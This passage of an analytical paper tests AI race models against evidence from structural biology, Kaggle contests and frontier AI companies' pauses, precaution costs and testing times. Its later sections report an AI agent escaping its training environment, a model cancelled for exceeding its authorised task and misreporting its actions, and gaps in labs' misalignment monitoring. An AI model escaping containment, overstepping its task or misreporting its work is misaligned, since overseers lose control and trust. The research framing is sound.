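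This counts against the simplest idea of a race, in which each company spends more because the others do. It is weaker evidence against Harris and Vickers's model, in which a rival's advance can make a close competitor work harder and a distant one give up, because the two responses can cancel out if the data contain both cases. The study also can't show whether competition makes companies careless, because it measures investment. Regulators require clinical trials, the most important precaution, before a drug goes on sale, so a company couldn't have won by skipping them.

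The leader is easier to identify in the disk drive industry, because anyone can compare how densely the drives store data. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more. This is the opposite of what Harris and Vickers predicted, but it fits earlier work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum. The leader has less to gain from innovating than its rivals do, because a better product would take sales from the leading product it already sells.

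Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, firms' difficulty raising money, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The effect was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many entrants. This supports the view that firms were responding to each other, because a firm that doesn't sell its drives has less reason to watch its competitors, and in a crowded market no single competitor matters much.

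For AI race models, the disk drive study is mainly a test of how teams respond to being ahead or behind. A lead was much less secure in the disk drive industry than in the evolutionary model with a near prize, where a half-step lead decides the race. But each new generation of drives gave firms another chance to win, so the industry resembles a series of races more than a single race to AGI. The firms that were behind innovated more, but the study doesn't show whether they took more risks to do it.

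### Quality lost to haste in structural biology

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, come closest to measuring what AI race models describe. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, exposes them to X-rays, builds a model that fits the results, and deposits it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that checks every structure with the same software. The resulting scores measure how well the team did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

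In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same protein without seeing each other's progress. Each chooses how long to work, m. Quality, Q(m), rises with time, but more and more slowly. The first to finish gets a share θ₁ of the project's value as credit, and the second gets a smaller share, θ₂. The chance that a rival is in the race is g, and each scientist believes that the rival started at most Δ years earlier or later, with every start date in that range equally likely. Under these assumptions, both stop working when

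Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(θ₁ − θ₂) / (2Δ[(1 − g/2)θ₁ + (g/2)θ₂]).

The left side is the rate at which more work improves quality. The right side is the discount rate, r, plus the rate at which more work reduces the credit the scientist can expect. Suppose Δ is one year, second place earns half the credit of first place, and discounting is negligible. If a rival is 10% likely, the scientist works until quality is improving by only 2.6% a year, but if a rival is 90% likely, the scientist stops while it is still improving by 29% a year. The 29% would rise to 82% if second place earned nothing.

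In this formula, a protein's importance matters only because important proteins attract more scientists, which raises g. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst. To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

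Hill and Stein's main sample has 20,434 structures. University and company teams deposited most of them, but publicly funded "structural genomics" groups deposited 4,219. These groups were supposed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and cared less about publishing first. Only 19% of their structures appeared in a paper, compared with 83% of the others. The next table converts Hill and Stein's estimates to months and standard deviations.

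| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Important against unimportant proteins, university and company teams | 2.4 months | 0.67 |
| The same, within one laboratory's projects | 1.5 months (not significant) | 0.49 |
| The same, compared with the change in structural genomics groups | 4.3 months | 0.39 |
| Human proteins against others | 2.0 months | 0.23 |
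| Proteins in a recorded race against others | 5.1 months | 0.02 (not significant) |

Quality may be lower for important proteins simply because they are harder to work on. Controlling for the proteins' size and complexity reduces the loss of quality in the top row by only about a tenth. The comparison with the structural genomics groups is a better test of this explanation, because harder proteins should lower the quality of their work too. Their quality did fall as importance rose, but by much less. Hill and Stein prefer the resulting estimate of about 0.4 standard deviations, and consider it conservative because these groups may also have competed a little.

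A loss of this size has practical consequences. It amounts to roughly 0.2 ångströms of resolution, the finest detail visible in the data (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The average structure has a resolution of 2.2 ångströms. Designing a drug from a structure requires about 2.5 ångströms or finer, and 35% of the structures from university and company teams miss that cutoff.

The bottom row is a problem for the theory because teams in recorded races finished sooner, but their structures weren't measurably worse. Hill and Stein suggest that this is because the archive shows only races in which both teams got close to the end, while scientists may also rush because they fear a rival who doesn't exist. This is plausible, but it makes the link between competition and poor quality indirect. Hill and Stein also used human proteins, which attract more competition, to estimate the effect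 of a race. Taken literally, their estimate implies that going from no chance of a race to certainty of one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either scientists' fear of rivals varies much more than recorded races do, or human proteins differ from others in some other way.

A survey experiment avoids these problems by assigning the level of competition at random. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that a rival was very likely (over 90%) and others that one was very unlikely (under 10%). The 309 who responded said they would spend 11 months on the project if a rival was likely and 17 months if one was unlikely. Their combined score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower when a rival was likely. A larger survey of 8,237 scientists gave broadly similar results in most of the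 other fields it covered. The questions were hypothetical, and only about a tenth of those contacted replied, so the survey is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Speed is not the same as skipped precautions

These figures are a poor basis for calibrating the speed advantage, s, since UNSAFE teams in the evolutionary model gain speed only by skipping precautions. The survey answers give 17/11, or about 1.5, the value that Han and colleagues usually assume. The comparison with structural genomics groups gives about 1.25, since it implies that competition takes 4.3 months off a project of about 1.8 years. But the biologists in the survey would finish a third sooner while giving up few checks, so most of their extra speed must come from elsewhere, perhaps from longer hours or from putting other projects aside.

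The structural genomics groups also show that fast work needn't be careless. They averaged 0.6 years from collecting their data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for the other teams, and their structures were no worse. They worked on simpler proteins and rarely wrote papers. To estimate s for an AI race, researchers would therefore have to measure how long precautions take as well as how fast the teams move.

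Later teams also spent time and money redoing poor structures. They eventually made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals, and the best version of a structure appeared on average about four years after the first. At about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under other assumptions about the price. Some of this spending may not be due to racing, because better equipment would have led scientists to redo some carefully made structures too.

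In AI race models, the corresponding harm may be impossible to repair. A biologist who rushes doesn't risk destroying the whole field's work, or even losing the credit for coming first. The study is therefore good evidence that people give up some quality to win, but it can't show how much they would give up if a mistake could ruin them or everyone else.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), an earlier study of the same field by Hill and Stein, estimated the size of the prize for finishing first. Teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although they received less attention than the winners. Scientists therefore rushed even though second place was worth a good deal, and Hill and Stein's model implies that they would rush more if the winner took everything. Some journals have promised to treat papers that come second like those that come first,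 which should reduce the pressure to rush.

Structural biologists once avoided racing through a custom. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left it to finish the structure. This was useful because it limited competition to growing the crystals, which depends largely on luck, and kept it out of the later work, which mostly rewards time and care. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. No one has measured why it failed, but the history fits the prediction that voluntary restraint is harder to maintain when there are more competitors.

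### How machine-learning teams respond to a gap

Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, gives a much more detailed record of who is ahead. A sponsor sets a problem, such as identifying plankton species from images, and teams submit predictions as often as the rules allow. A public leaderboard shows their scores immediately. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2021) analysed 842,089 submissions from 57 contests. Prizes ranged from $1,000 to $500,000, and contests averaged 894 teams.

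Teams that were further behind were more likely to quit. When a submission scored one standard deviation further below the best score so far, it was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be the team's last. This is a large effect, since only about 6% of submissions were a team's last. But the effect almost disappeared among teams that at some point scored in the top quarter, so the contests don't show that serious competitors give up when they fall behind.

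Lemus and Marshall also found that submissions fell by about 2% overall after someone raised the best score by a significant amount. Teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the rest submitted about 4% less. This looks like strong teams trying harder and weak ones giving up, but grouping teams by where they finished may exaggerate the difference. A team that keeps working after a rival's breakthrough is more likely to finish in the top ten, so some teams may be in that group because they kept working.

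Lemus and Marshall (2023), in *Teamwork in Contests*, found that greater competitive pressure led more participants to form teams, and that teamwork improved results even though forming a team had drawbacks. Most AI race models keep the number of teams fixed, so they can't show competitors joining forces.

Kaggle contests can test how effort changes with a team's position. They are a poorer test of speed, because the best score at the deadline wins regardless of when it was submitted. They are also of little use for studying the effect of the number of rivals, since a contest with 900 teams is very different from a race between a few AI companies, and popular contests differ from unpopular ones in more than size. Most importantly, a bad submission harms nobody, so a team can't gain an advantage by taking a risk that might destroy its own prize or everyone else's.

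### Estimating a model on some contests and testing it on others

Kaggle's scoring system illustrates how to test a model. Teams receive one set of data with the answers and another without them. Kaggle uses part of the second set for the public leaderboard and keeps the rest for the final ranking, so a team can't win just by adjusting its predictions to improve its public score. The public and final scores have a correlation of 0.99, yet the team at the top of the public leaderboard won only 29 of the 57 contests, and one winner had been 54th on that leaderboard.

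A model of the teams' behaviour needs a similar test, in which researchers estimate its numbers from some contests and then use it to predict others. Lemus and Marshall's model shows what this would involve. After each submission, a team starts another or quits for good. It continues if the cost is below the expected gain, Γ, with both measured as shares of the prize. The chance that the cost is below any level x is x^σ, so the team continues with probability Γ^σ. Lemus and Marshall estimated the model in three steps:

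1. They measured how often teams joined, how long submissions took, and what scores stronger and weaker teams achieved.
2. They measured how often teams continued in different situations, and used this to simulate the rest of the contest 200 times and calculate Γ.
3. They chose the σ that made the teams' actual decisions most likely.

In a $25,000 contest run by the travel company Expedia, σ was 0.0042. At that value, a team continues 97% of the time if it expects another submission to gain it $25, and 95% of the time if it expects to gain 25 cents. So even a hundredfold difference in expected winnings explains little about who quits. Many participants presumably enter to learn, build a reputation or enjoy themselves.

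The model's predictions of the number of submissions in each contest had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual numbers. This isn't an out-of-sample test, because Lemus and Marshall estimated the model separately for each contest and compared it with that same contest. They also gave the model the actual number of teams as an input. Across 51 of the 57 contests, that number alone has a correlation of 0.96 with the total number of submissions (both on a logarithmic scale), although the comparison is rough because the model covers only the stronger teams. A useful test would have to show that the model predicts better than a simple rule such as "about 17 submissions per team".

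The estimated costs are also hard to interpret. Teams stayed active for less time in contests with larger prizes, and the model fits this by assigning those contests higher costs, so the estimated cost of a submission rises almost in proportion to the prize. Larger prizes may go with harder problems, or teams may not respond much to money. Without a separate measure of cost, such as hours worked, the model can fit either case equally well.

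A proper test could use 40 of the contests to estimate the model, including how costs vary with the prize. Researchers would then fix those estimates and predict when teams quit in the remaining 17, using only what was known before those contests began. They would have to set aside whole contests rather than a random selection of submissions. Submissions to the same contest share its prize and difficulty, so a random split could let information about the test contests into the estimates.

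Lemus and Marshall tested their model by changing the contest rules. The model predicted that hiding the leaderboard would reduce submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%. They then ran 44 small contests, each with five invited students and a $50 gift card as the prize, and randomly chose half to have no leaderboard. Those contests averaged about 8 submissions, compared with 39 in the others, and their best scores were also lower.

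The model predicted the direction correctly, but submissions fell by about 80%. The experiment isn't a fair test of the predicted size, because small student contests differ a lot from Kaggle's usual ones. The students without a leaderboard also got no feedback, whereas teams in the model still see their own scores. Some may have stopped submitting because they couldn't tell whether their work was improving, rather than because they couldn't see their rivals' scores.

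This kind of test matters for race models because their main purpose is to predict what happens when incentives change. A model can fit existing contests well and still be wrong about the effect of a new rule. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) again combines a model with a randomised trial, this time to study prizes that depend on how a contest unfolds as well as on the final ranking. The same approach could test a baseline race model by estimating it on races without an incentive, recording its prediction of the incentive's effect, and then adding the incentive to randomly chosen races. The races would have to include a precaution that teams can skip and a loss that they can cause each other, because ordinary Kaggle contests cannot show how teams respond to a shared danger.

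## What the record of frontier AI companies can test

Frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable systems, face the shared danger that Kaggle contests lack. But researchers can't impose an incentive on a random half of these companies, so they have to rely on what the companies publish, what outsiders measure and what journalists find out. Before using this evidence to test a model, they have to decide which observation represents which quantity in the model.

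### How far apart the teams are

The gap between teams is the easiest quantity to measure, at least for models that companies have released. Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

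Other measures give different gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average of 4 months on its general index in early 2026. For hacking skill, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported 4 to 7 months in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months in October. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and gives 4 to 6 months when the questions are public but 8 to 10 months when they are secret. Public tests may make open models look better than they are if the developers train on the questions.

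In the one-shot model with public information, the leader's safety level is ∆/e, where e is the enmity between teams and ∆ is the lead divided by what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. A lead measured in days therefore has to be divided by the number of days that full precautions take. Suppose the leader is 64 days ahead, as the closed frontier was when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. If full precautions take 180 days, ∆ is 0.36, and at maximum enmity (e = 1) the leader gives up almost two thirds of its safety. If they take 60 days, the leader can adopt all of them and still stay ahead.

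Release dates can also understate the gap because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. These comparisons leave out a closed company's nearest rival, which is usually another closed company.

### What precautions cost

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. The loss was in one skill, which probably few paying customers wanted. Even with this precaution, Kimi still led the open-weight models overall.

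To estimate the speed advantage, s, researchers need to know how much time safety measures take. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives two more usable figures. Monitoring models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

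A company that skipped the monitoring could do up to 1.2 times as much of that work on the same computers. If a development cycle takes 13 weeks without a pause and 15 with one, a company that doesn't pause is 1.15 times as fast. Both figures are well below the 1.5 that Han and colleagues usually assume. However, they cover only two precautions, and more computing power doesn't speed up progress proportionally.

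In the evolutionary model, the disaster risk above which SAFE spreads barely depends on s. With a near prize, lowering s from 1.5 to 1.15 reduces that threshold from 0.78 to 0.71. The same change reduces the other threshold, above which the teams would be better off if they all played SAFE, from 0.33 to 0.13. A rough estimate of s is therefore enough to locate the top of the dilemma zone but not the bottom.

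### Who finds out

The detection probability, p_fo, depends heavily on which precaution a team skips. Anyone can download an open-weight model and check whether it refuses dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes such a check by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks.

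What happens inside a company is much harder to see. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. OpenAI disclosed a similar weakness in August, saying its earlier monitoring hadn't covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

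These cases show that lapses occur and that the public may learn of them late, but researchers can't use them to calculate the probability that a lapse is detected, because nobody knows how many remain hidden. Researchers could estimate that probability from two independent searches. Suppose auditors find 10 lapses at a company and employees separately report 8, 4 of which the auditors also found. The auditors found half of the lapses that employees reported, so they probably find about half of all lapses. The true share would be lower if both groups tend to notice the same obvious lapses. In the evolutionary model, a team whose lapse is detected also loses its customers, so researchers would need sales data to see whether that happened.

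### What the companies did, and why they say they did it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, after an April 2025 update, the framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The update also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

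This clause resembles the Conditionally Safe strategy of copying a rival. OpenAI's reasoning makes sense without a race, because a safeguard prevents less harm once a similar system is available without one. The racing explanation is that OpenAI doesn't want to lose business to a less careful competitor. The two explanations predict different behaviour if OpenAI ever uses the clause. Under the first, it will relax only the safeguards against the danger that the rival's system already poses, while under the second, it will relax whichever safeguards delay it the most.

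Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic's explanation concerned what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on. A company in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt could give this reason, because pausing alone is the company's worst outcome in both games.

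If Anthropic is in a stag hunt, it should pause once its rivals verifiably do. OpenAI's slowdown that summer was the closest thing to a test of this. On August 18, OpenAI said that its largest planned training run was on hold, and according to Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two weeks later. This is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would reciprocate, because OpenAI hadn't stopped. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September and followed it with two more models, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

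OpenAI's slowdown is harder to reconcile with a race in which everyone is always UNSAFE. In August, OpenAI found that Astra might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements. Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety, and noted that OpenAI had committed to do so in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore followed its own rule, at least for a while, in the same year that Anthropic gave up a similar one.

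Another pause came in September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it. On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the company said it did so because the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it truthfully reported what it had done. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

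*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The decision is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes delay a product over safety, but weaker evidence that OpenAI sacrificed profit to do so. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides the fact, so ordinary quality control might have led to the same decision. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, which made one missing upgrade less costly.

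*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Every race model assumes this kind of disadvantage. However, OpenAI mentioned it while arguing for shared rules that would stop cautious companies from being left behind, and a large disadvantage strengthens that argument. Lost customers or a lower market share would be better evidence.

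Testing times have moved in both directions. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months. This may reflect racing, but OpenAI was also automating its tests at the time, which could shorten them without making them less thorough. By September 2026, it was adding steps. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

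### A test that a model could fail

Anyone can find a racing interpretation for a decision after the fact. A better test would include every major release over several years, whether or not it made the news, and record the following for each:

- the planned release date, which the company gives to an independent auditor before testing starts, and the actual date
- when testing began, and how much of a fixed list of tests the company completed
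- the model's capability, and the company's lead or lag at the time
- any rival release during testing, and how much it raised the best public score

To test whether rivals' releases lead companies to cut testing short, researchers should estimate a company's chance of finishing on each day of testing and check whether it rises soon after a rival's release. They should also check whether the company finishes earlier than it had planned. Comparing the lengths of testing periods that included a rival's release with those that didn't would be misleading, because longer periods are more likely to include one. Suppose half of all models need 20 days of testing and half need 60, rivals release something every 30 days on average, and nobody reacts to anybody. The periods that include a release would average 46 days and the others 28, so rival releases would seem to make companies more careful even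 though they had no effect.

The models disagree about what such data would show:

| Model | After a rival's release | Who cuts testing more | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot race, capabilities public | The leader tests less if the rival has come closer | The leader, since the runner-up already takes fewer precautions | Leaders test as much when the gap is small |
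| One-shot race, each team knows only its own capability | No change | Laggards, at all times | Laggards test as much as leaders |
| Repeated race between Conditionally Safe teams | Each team copies how careful the rival was | Neither | Testing shortens even after a carefully tested release |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms expect each other to pace | A follower hurries until it is level, then slows down | Followers | Firms keep hurrying after drawing level |
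| Pattern among people in the laboratory race | Careful players who fall behind hurry | Laggards that were careful before | Careful laggards don't change |

The researchers would have to write down these predictions, and how large a change would count, before seeing any data. They would also need to know how much testing companies did at the start, because if no company reacted to rivals, it might be that all of them were careful regardless, or that none had any precautions left to cut. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* needs a different test because the laboratories in its model choose one constant research share for the whole race. It predicts that they will all raise that share when a serious new competitor enters. If such a competitor entered and stayed, and the shares did not rise, that would count against the model.

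### Few companies and a changing technology

Suppose five companies each release four major models a year, half of them after an important release by a rival. Testing averages 40 days, with a standard deviation of 20. Researchers could reliably detect a cut in testing time of about 26 days or more with one year of data, and of about 15 days or more with three. They would need even more data than this because releases from the same company resemble each other. Companies also release models so often that few testing periods would pass without a release by a rival. In September 2026 alone, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released three models. The test should therefore count only rival releases that raise the best score by some minimum amount.

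Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI publishes a lot about its pauses, so it dominates the evidence here, while a company that quietly shortened its testing might leave no trace. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report on models that the public can't examine. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, release dates will reflect less and less of the race.

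A measure that companies could report for unreleased models would help. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, as a basis for common limits on development. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard to predict, with a total difficulty of 100. If one splits it into 50 tokens and the other into 70, the first scores 2 per token and the second scores 1.43, so the second looks better at predicting although it isn't. Dividing the total difficulty by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to use the same text.

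The technology changes during the period researchers study. Automation shortens testing, while new dangers, such as Astra's hacking ability, lengthen it. Comparing companies over the same months controls for changes that affect them all equally. But this comparison doesn't help when a rival's release reveals a new danger, which could lead a careful company to test for longer just as competition pushes it to test for less time.

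Four years without an AI catastrophe are also very weak evidence about the disaster risk. Even with a constant hazard of 75% a year, there would be a 5% chance of no catastrophe in that time. Ruling out a hazard of 3% a year, the upper cutoff in the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, at the same 5% level would take a century without a catastrophe. Escaped agents and other incidents happen more often, but nobody knows how many of them to expect for each catastrophe. The companies' conduct depends on how large they believe the risk is, and their beliefs may be far from the truth.

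### The baseline that nobody can observe

Frontier companies have never raced without outside restraints. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Tech Brew reported in mid-2026 that the US government was pressing Meta to submit models for review, and that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals. A release date from that period may therefore reflect a government's decision more than a company's testing. Companies also fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

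The two-team race from the first section shows why this matters. Suppose an UNSAFE team already expects to lose L per round to lawsuits, regulators and departing customers, in the units of that example. Facing a SAFE rival at s = 1.5, it gets 3(1 − p_r) − L if it is UNSAFE and 1 if it is SAFE. It therefore stays SAFE when

p_r > 1 − (1 + L)/3.

| Existing penalty, L | Disaster risk above which a team stays SAFE |
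|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 |

Someone who sees two careful companies can't tell whether they believe the danger is great or fear being sued. They would stay careful without the law if they believed the danger was great, but might not if they feared being sued.

Researchers should therefore test a model with the existing penalties included, and remove them only once it has predicted the companies' behaviour. The test requires penalties that vary while the danger stays the same. Suppose researchers found that companies facing careful rivals stopped being careful when L fell below 0.8. The formula would then imply that the companies believe the risk of disaster is 0.4. With L at zero, each company would get 1.8 by being UNSAFE against a SAFE rival and 0.9 when both were UNSAFE, compared with 1 when both were SAFE. The inferred baseline would be a dilemma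 that nobody had observed.

Such variation is hard to find because a company that sells the same model everywhere may follow the strictest law everywhere. Rules that apply only above a certain size offer a better opportunity. Lehane wants federal safety requirements to cover only the few laboratories at the frontier, and a law of that kind would let researchers compare developers just above and just below the threshold. But developers might stay small to avoid the rules, and those near the threshold may be too far behind the leaders to resemble them.

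The result of the last step, setting the penalties to zero, depends on the model. Two models can predict behaviour equally well while L stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and still give different predictions for what happens without any penalty. The result is therefore a range of baselines, one for each model that has passed the test.

For most policy questions, researchers have to imagine a smaller change, in which only the new rule is absent. Timing can still mislead them. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it signed the White House Accord, so researchers who simply compare releases before and after the signing could credit the accord with caution that preceded it.
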